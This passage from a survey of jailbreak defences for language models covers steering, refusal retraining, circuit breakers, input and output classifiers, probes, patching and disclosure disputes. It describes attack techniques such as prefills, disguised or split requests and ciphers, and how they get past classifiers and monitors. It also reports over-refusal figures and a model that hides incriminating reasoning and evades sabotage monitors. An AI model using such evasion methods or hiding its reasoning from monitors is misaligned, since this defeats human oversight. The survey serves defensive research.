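| Combined | 2 + 2 × (3 − 2) = 4 | 4 + 2 × (3.5 − 4.5) = 2 |

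The unchanged model would give the refusing word a probability of 12%. After steering, that probability is 88%, and the model starts to refuse.

On the prefill attack that Deng and colleagues studied, steering cut the success rate on JailbreakBench from 26% to 11% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 36% to 9% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Steering with random heads cut it only to 24% and 30%, so the choice of heads matters.

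Steering requires a lot of computation because it runs the model three times per token. It also lowered Qwen's score on a standard instruction-following test from 72.5 to 61.6. Amplifying randomly chosen heads lowered the score to 65.1, so much of the damage seems to come from combining the runs rather than from the choice of heads.

The researchers addressed both problems with distillation, training a copy of the model to reproduce the steered model's token probabilities in a single run. The distilled Qwen model scored 71.9 for following instructions, close to the original, and had an attack success rate of 8%. Ordinary training on refusals produced an attack success rate of 18% and an instruction score of 59.2. On Llama, ordinary training stopped about as many attacks as distillation, but distillation again preserved more of the model's ability.

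These results are somewhat inflated, because Deng and colleagues chose α by its success on the same two sets of requests they used for the final test. At an α of 1, the attack success rate for Llama on JailbreakBench would have been 20%. They also did not measure over-refusal, which matters for a method that pushes every token towards refusing.

### Training past the first few words

Shallow alignment suggests countering continuation pressure more directly, by training the model to refuse after a bad start. Qi and colleagues did this for ordinary answers, with what they call safety recovery examples. RECAP and Self-ReSET later did it for written reasoning.

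Each training example consists of a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. In half of the examples k is 0, and in the rest it is a random number from 1 to 100. The model learns to predict only the refusal. For a model that must not reveal the endings of detective novels, the partial answer and refusal might read "The poison was in the I cannot give away the ending."

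Qi and colleagues used 256 such examples to retrain Llama-2-7B-Chat, together with harmless requests and the model's own earlier answers to them:

| Attack | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automatically found string (AdvBench) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Repeated sampling at varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

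The retrained model's predictions also differed clearly from the base model's at later positions in harmful answers. Its win rate in a comparison of general answer quality fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training consisted largely of prefills, so the improvement on the other two attacks is better evidence that depth matters than the improvement on prefill attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* also links stronger suppression late in the answer to better resistance to prefills, though its training used no recovery examples.

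The opposite approach is to protect the first few words. It is meant for companies that let customers fine-tune a model, which can undo its refusals. Qi and colleagues multiply the training signal for each token by

w = 2 / (1 + rᵝ)

where r is the token's present probability divided by its probability in the original model. At the start r is 1, so w is 1 and training proceeds as usual. Suppose training has made a token 100 times as likely. With β set to 2, as it is for the second to fifth tokens, w falls to about 0.0002, and training practically stops changing that token. With β at 0.1, as it is after the fifth token, w is still about 0.77.

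When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on harmful examples, the share of harmful answers rose to 88.9% with the usual method but only to 4.6% with this limit. Customers who fine-tune for harmless purposes lose little performance on a summarization task (50.1 instead of 51.7), but more on mathematics problems (37.4 instead of 41.7). The limit protects a model only while its developer controls the fine-tuning, because someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

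### Circuit breakers

Two defences from 2024 act on the model's internal states and don't depend on knowing how a particular jailbreak works. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) reasoned that an attacker can vary the prompt endlessly, but any successful attack has to put the model into the states that produce harmful text. Training that makes those states unusable should therefore block attacks regardless of the prompt.

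Representation rerouting compares the states of the original model and the retrained one on the same harmful text, and penalizes the cosine between them whenever it is above zero. If the original state is (3, 4), a new state of (4, 3) has a cosine of 0.96 and a high penalty, while (4, −3) has a cosine of 0 and no penalty. A second term keeps the states on harmless text close to the original ones. The harmful examples often contain only an answer, because including the request would make the model refuse before it reached the states being retrained. A model retrained this way may break off into incoherent text instead of declining politely.

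On Llama 3 8B, the average attack success rate over ten tests fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and the success rate of prefill attacks fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. The model's conversation quality score barely changed, from 8.05 to 8.00.

A month after Zou and colleagues' paper appeared, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% success rate for an attack that alters the numbers encoding the input tokens, which requires access to the model's weights. Zou and colleagues had reported 9.6% for an attack of this kind on Llama. Schwinn's result contradicts the claim that the harmful states had become unreachable, but it does not mean that ordinary prompts succeed as often.

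Ordinary prompts sometimes get through circuit breakers. Xu and colleagues tested circuit breakers on a Llama model against 13 attacks. They reduced the success of ten attacks by at least 76%, but the reduction was only 24% for an attack spread over several turns and 29% for one that uses program code. Chua and colleagues tried several settings when retraining Qwen2.5-7B with circuit breakers, but lowered its harm score only from 0.632 to 0.509.

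### Latent adversarial training

Most adversarial training relies on attacking prompts. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, attack the model's internal states instead. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Find a small change δ to the states over the prompt that makes a given harmful answer as likely as possible.
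2. With δ in place, adjust the weights so that the model refuses.

The changes, δ, act on four layers spread through the network, and a limit on their size keeps them from overwhelming the model. The hope is that δ stands in for the effects of many prompts, including ones nobody has written yet.

On Llama 3 8B, prefills succeeded 48.8% of the time before the training, 13.5% after ordinary refusal training, and 6.8% after the full method. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, but its score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The full method also included attacks on the encoding of the input tokens, so the changes to deeper layers may not account for all of the improvement. The full method took nine times as much computation as refusal training, while an earlier method that searched for attacking text during training took more than 6,000 times as much.

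Sheshadri and colleagues still found working jailbreaks by hand, though with some difficulty. A small change to internal states evidently does not reproduce every effect a prompt can have.

### ASGuard: repairing one weakness

Some models refuse a harmful request in the present tense but comply when asked how people did the same thing in the past. *ASGuard* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) tries to repair only this weakness.

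The researchers began by tracing circuits, the connected components that contribute most to an answer. They compared the circuits for requests that became successful jailbreaks in the past tense with those for requests the model refused in both tenses, and identified the attention heads that appeared only in the successful cases. On Llama 3.1 8B, setting these heads to zero cut the attack success rate from 42% to 29%, while removing random heads generally changed it by only one or two percentage points. The heads therefore contribute to the weakness, but most of the successful attacks do not depend on them.

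Next, they trained a multiplier for each number in these heads' outputs so that the model would refuse, which lowered the attack success rate to 13%. Finally, they fine-tuned the whole model on refusals with the multipliers in place, then removed them. Because the multipliers suppress the vulnerable heads during fine-tuning, the model learns to refuse without relying on those heads, and it continues to do so after the multipliers are removed. The final rate was 8% on Llama.

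When Park and colleagues traced the circuits again after the repair, most of the original heads were no longer listed as vulnerable, but two others were. These two had previously appeared in both successful and failed attacks, so the repair seems to have moved part of the weakness to them.

### The price in over-refusal

The abstract of *ASGuard* says that the method minimizes over-refusal, but its main results show a large increase. Park and colleagues used a collection of harmless prompts selected to be difficult:

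| Model | Past-tense attacks that succeed, before and after | Hard harmless prompts refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% → 8% | 28.9% → 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% → 8% | 12.9% → 70.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38% → 19% | 70.5% → 88.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 28% → 9% | 43.5% → 69.2% |

The method compares well mainly with harsher ones, such as fine-tuning Qwen on a mixture with 30% past-tense refusals, which stopped every attack but made the model refuse 98.5% of the harmless prompts. Park and colleagues' overall score, which combines several measures, also rewards refusing toxic prompts, and this partly offsets the penalty for refusing harmless ones.

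Retraining tends to cause over-refusal because a model can learn to refuse harmful examples by refusing more of everything. Attack success rate doesn't measure this, since a model that refuses every prompt gets a perfect score. Adding harmless examples to the training data reduces over-refusal, but only on similar prompts. Casual chats, for example, do little to stop the model from refusing a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

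Over-refusal rates are hard to compare across studies. The original Llama 3.1 8B refuses 10.9% of the harmless prompts in XSTest but 28.9% of those in Park and colleagues' harder collection. Training settings matter even more. Chua and colleagues found that circuit breakers left Llama's over-refusal on XSTest almost unchanged, at 11.3%, while Park and colleagues' version refused 84.8% of the hard prompts. RepBend, another method that reshapes internal states, made Qwen refuse every harmless XSTest prompt in Chua and colleagues' study but left its over-refusal slightly below the original level in Park and colleagues'. HARC's low over-refusal figures would be more convincing if it had also passed the harder test.

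### Does knowing the mechanism help?

HARC, Head Competition Steering and ASGuard all rely on an argument that one can set out as follows:

1. Experiments can identify an internal cause of jailbreaks.
2. Training can change that cause while leaving the rest of the model's behaviour alone.
3. New attacks will depend on the same cause.
4. A defence aimed at that cause will therefore work better than one designed without knowledge of it.

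The comparisons with random heads support the first premise, although the heads researchers have found explain only part of each weakness. HARC and the distilled version of Head Competition Steering support the second premise on the models tested. ASGuard preserved general knowledge but made the model less willing to answer harmless questions.

The third premise is the most doubtful. HARC did work against three kinds of attack absent from its training data, and ASGuard's fix for past-tense attacks also lowered the success rate of automatically found attack strings on Llama from 15% to 1%. General caution could explain part of ASGuard's result, since the model also refused many harmless prompts. More importantly, nobody designed these attacks to get past these defences. An adaptive attacker, who knows how a defence works, can look for harmful requests that don't activate the protected signals,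 or that work through components the training did not change. Chua and colleagues say they did not test HARC against such attackers. Circuit breakers are a discouraging precedent, since a modified attack defeated them within weeks even though Zou and colleagues had described them as "attack-agnostic".

Refusal depends on several directions and many features, so a defence that strengthens one direction may leave an attacker free to weaken the others. Retraining has an advantage over editing one feature at a time because it can alter many features together, even when the penalty measures only one or two directions. It is unknown whether HARC does this, because Chua and colleagues examined its effects mainly along the directions it had trained.

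A precise change can also be easier to reverse. An attacker with access to the weights needed about 160 harmful examples to undo HARC on Llama, and about 400 to undo circuit breakers, which alter the model's states more broadly. Chua and colleagues attribute this to HARC's narrow focus, which also protects the model's other abilities.

These experiments also tested a limited range of models. Apart from HARC's tests on models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, they all used open models with 7 to 9 billion. Park and colleagues warn that their approach may not work on models with a different architecture or training history, and that very small models are too sensitive to changes in their attention heads.

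Knowledge of the mechanism has so far done more to reduce side effects than to stop attacks. On Llama, plain preference training gave a lower harm score than HARC, but it made the model refuse nearly half of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Commercial developers have also made large gains by other means. In Xu and colleagues' tests of 13 attacks, the average success rate was 59.2% on GPT-3.5 Turbo but 16.8% on OpenAI's o1-mini and 23.2% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers attribute the improvement to training models to reason about safety, extensive outside testing, and several layers of protection, though they could not examine how the companies had built these models.

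## Defences around the model, and patching

Developers who host a model on their own servers can add safeguards that work even when the model fails to refuse. Most of these are classifiers, separate models that check text for harmful content. When a classifier flags a request or an answer, the software around the model blocks it.

### What each monitor can catch

An input classifier reads the request before the model answers, and an output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. A probe reads the model's internal states instead of the text, either during the request or during the answer. They differ in how well they can catch an answer that a jailbreak has set off:

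| Monitor | When it can first act | Plain harmful request with a prefill | Disguised harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier, or probe on the request | Before the first word of the answer | Likely to catch it | May miss it |
| Probe during the answer | Once the model's states show harm | Can stop the answer early | Can catch it if the model recognizes the harm while writing |
| Output classifier | Once the text itself looks harmful | Can stop the answer partway | Can catch it unless the answer is in disguise too |

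A prefill comes after the request, so it can't affect a probe or an input classifier that reads only the request. But a disguise changes the text they read. Chua and colleagues measured low harm scores for requests disguised as program code, so a probe that relies on that score would miss many of them.

A probe on the request would probably have missed the hidden-word prompt, because the prompt left most of Claude 3.5 Haiku's harm features inactive. An output classifier could have stopped the answer after Haiku wrote the word and restated the task in plain text, before it listed any ingredients.

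Defenders can also monitor a model's hidden written reasoning, as *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) recommends. A plan to comply may appear there in plain words even if the answer is encoded. Monitoring works only while the reasoning stays informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade monitors in tests that ask it to carry out sabotage.

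### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed tests of such a system. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. It might permit explanations of household chemicals and forbid advice on obtaining restricted ones. A language model writes requests and answers for each category, and the researchers create more examples by translating these, rewording them and adding known jailbreak techniques. They then train an input classifier and an output classifier on this data. To cover a new kind of harm, they can edit the list and generate new training data.

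The output classifier has to judge an answer from its beginning. After each token, it estimates the probability that the whole text will turn out to be harmful, and the software stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. The estimate used in training is

p = (1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far

where ω rises from 0 to 1 as training goes on. The highest score matters because the software cannot take back a decision to stop. If the scores after three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 and the threshold is 0.5, the answer ends at the second token, however harmless the third would have looked.

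In the main test, 183 active participants attacked a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They looked for a single method that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with rewards of up to $15,000. Over an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. One reported attack seemed to succeed, but a software error had let up to 128 further tokens through after the classifier flagged the answer. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical.

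Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of each layer of defence on a sample of the participants' prompts. The attack success rate was about 14% with Claude's safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. Even a model without safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of the prompts, probably because the participants had softened their questions to get past the classifiers. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what would happen with more direct requests.

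An improved version used smaller classifiers and covered chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same work, reports that this version cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which could be due to chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and computing costs rose by 23.7%.

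Anthropic then opened a guarded model to the public for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Successful approaches included ciphers, role play and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones.

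The conditions favoured the attackers in two ways. They learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone seeking real instructions could find out only by following them. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas a company could normally change them in response to the attacks it saw.

### Reading the answer together with the request

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe two ways around the older design. An attacker can scatter the pieces of a forbidden request through a harmless text, which may get past the input classifier, or have the model write an answer that makes sense only when read with the request, which may get past the output classifier. Such disguises can make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with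 one disguise and to 49% with another. The gap between those scores suggests that an attacker could find disguises that weaken the model less.

An exchange classifier closes part of this gap by checking the answer together with the request as the answer is generated. By itself it uses more compute than the older pair of classifiers, so the researchers added a lightweight first stage that checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe on the guarded model's internal states.

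| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

A jailbreak counts as serious here if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions. Nobody got such answers to all eight from the final system in about 1,736 hours.

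The newer system clearly uses less compute, about one-fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier, but it is less certain that it is more secure than the older design. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average. If attempts were independent, a system with that same rate would still produce one or none about 12% of the time. The two systems also guarded different models.

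Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the year before. But their rebuilt version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than the new design.

### Following internal states while the model writes

The probe takes almost no extra compute to run because the model has already computed the states. It scores each token for harm and smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word can't trigger a block.

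Training such a probe is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange, while the harm may begin late in the answer. If training pushed the probe to call every token of a harmful exchange harmful, it would learn to distrust innocent openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the training error at each token t by

wₜ = exp(zₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ / τ)

where zₜ is the smoothed score, τ controls how sharply the weights differ, and the sum runs over all the tokens. With τ at 1 and scores of −2, 0 and 3, the last token gets about 95% of the weight and the first less than 1%. Training thus concentrates on the place where the probe detects harm most clearly. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting penalizes a confident false alarm heavily.

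In a month of ordinary traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a text classifier, and the system based its decision on

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The judgments of the probe and a text classifier overlapped less than those of two text classifiers, which helps explain why the combination did better than either part alone. To get past both, a jailbreak has to look acceptable as text and also keep the guarded model's internal states from revealing the harm.

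OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that, with GPT-5.6, the company also added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity to its cybersecurity safeguards. Inserting the tokens that open the assistant's turn, as in *Any-Depth Alignment*, might make these classifiers more accurate.

None of these systems is unbreakable. Experts outside Anthropic's reward programme used automated tools and a good deal of effort to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe. UK AISI later developed a fully automated attack that broke Constitutional Classifiers.

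### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It stops 99 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its blocks are correct. In general,

share of correct blocks = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, or share of requests that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Perfect detection would barely change the result, but halving the false alarms would raise the share of correct blocks to about 17%. This is why developers work so hard to lower a false-alarm rate that already looks tiny.

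False alarms also disproportionately affect people who ask about science. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

A single block is therefore poor evidence that a user means harm, though repeated blocks are better evidence. If false alarms were independent, someone who sent 20 harmless requests would have about a 0.02% chance of setting off two or more. But they are not independent for a chemist, whose subject keeps triggering them.

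Developers can also accept blocking more harmless requests in order to miss fewer attacks. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but resemble harmful ones closely enough for its classifiers to block them. It made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models, so its classifiers block some ordinary security work.

### What a patch involves

A patch is a change to a deployed system that stops a known jailbreak from working. A thorough one takes five steps:

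1. Someone reports the jailbreak in enough detail for others to repeat it.
2. The developer reproduces it and finds out which safeguards failed. Turning them off one at a time helps, and OpenAI has let UK AISI's testers do this with some of its safeguards.
3. The developer varies the wording, disguise and subject to find the wider class of attacks that work for the same reason.
4. The developer updates a safeguard, for example by adding examples of that class to a classifier's training data.
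5. The developer retests the reported jailbreak, its variants and older attacks, along with harmless requests that resemble them.

Suppose a model must not give away the endings of detective novels, and a user gets the murderer's name by hiding the question in the first letters of a shopping list's items. A filter that matches this exact list blocks only that prompt, so the user can get around it by changing the items. A classifier trained on many kinds of hidden question could block the whole class of attacks. If it is trained carelessly, though, it will also block people who want help with word puzzles, an error that only a retest on harmless puzzles would reveal.

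Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected providers to have blocked the widely shared texts but not the techniques behind them. A high blocking rate on a reported attack is therefore weak evidence that a patch also blocks other attacks that use the same technique. The same caution applies to the high blocking rate of the classifier that Anthropic added before Fable 5 returned.

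In May 2026, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reported that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request but complied with all of them under a public jailbreak written for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. The testers used the jailbreak text unchanged and needed about 15 minutes. Running old attacks against the new model before release would have revealed the problem.

The testers used DeepSeek's official interface, where the company could still add a classifier. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without one, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

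OpenAI says it retests its models against earlier jailbreaks and has a team on call 24 hours a day to handle new ones. After UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but The Decoder reports that a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

### The dispute over disclosure

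Developers can only patch the jailbreaks they know about. Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper argued in August 2026 that outside researchers often have nowhere suitable to report one. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI's safety address a universal jailbreak, with evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

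OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants have to sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. The agreements don't make clear whether a researcher may warn another company whose model has the same weakness, which makes it harder to block a class of attacks across the industry.

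Some secrecy is justified because publishing a working jailbreak before it is patched lets attackers use it. Gleave and Barton-Cooper accept this but want the secrecy to end once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. They propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them and notify every affected developer, much as a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University has done for software flaws since 1988. CNAS would give a similar role to government agencies.

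Google has objected that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so a disclosure programme is unsuitable for them. Gleave and Barton-Cooper reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both claims can be true, because a developer can update a classifier quickly while the weakness in the model remains. But even a slow repair has to start with a report, so Google's objection is a better reason to allow more time for fixes than to have no reporting channel.

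Anthropic's own practice weakens the case for permanent secrecy. Its jailbreak programme for Fable 5 requires no confidentiality agreement. Researchers may tell other developers what they find, and may publish it after coordinating the date. However, the programme pays nothing and covers only cybersecurity.

### How deployed systems hold up

FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026 compares complete hosted systems, including any classifiers their developers run. Timm and colleagues broke public jailbreaks into 67 building blocks and recombined them. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose 500 more. They tried each combination on a few harmful requests and ran larger tests only on the promising ones. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of 72 requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber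 threats.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, expert's combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |

For cyberattacks alone, the cost for Grok 4.5 was $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). All these figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than as real prices.

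The $14,000 is an estimated minimum cost if a universal jailbreak exists, and it isn't evidence about whether one does. If 3 in every 1,000 combinations worked, a random search of this size would still miss them all about 5% of the time.

The automated judges were also strict, missing 23.6% of the successes that people identified in a validation sample. If they missed the same share everywhere, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall short of the threshold. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted, but the gap between the two pairs of models is too wide for undercounting to explain.

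More importantly, the leaderboard leaves out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. Timm and colleagues also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but UK AISI's experts had found one in six hours in April. They also broke Fable 5 in single-turn conversations within hours. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* reports that the institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, some within hours.

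OpenAI says it reproduced and countered the specific attacks on GPT-5.6 before release, which may have contributed to its good result in July. But Gleave and Barton-Cooper wrote in August that someone had since found another universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. A system can therefore resist low-effort recombinations of known techniques and still be jailbroken by a skilled team within a working day.

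A model's resistance to jailbreaks also depends on the subject of the request, because developers have concentrated their effort, including separate classifiers, on certain kinds of misuse. In the talk on UK AISI's work, Davies describes one model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about ten minutes on other harmful requests. Across developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

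OpenAI released its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. It refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training methods for the improvement. The choice of prompts may explain part of the gap because, according to the system card, automated attackers wrote the fixed set of jailbreaks to defeat earlier GPT models. Half of the set came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, so that half is a fairer test of whether Astra resists new attacks.

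The system card's jailbreak tests exclude the production classifiers, so they measure only the model's own refusals. If the 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol also excludes them, it contrasts sharply with that model's clean result on the leaderboard, where the classifiers were running. That contrast would be consistent with safeguards around the model doing much of the blocking, though the two tests also used different prompts.
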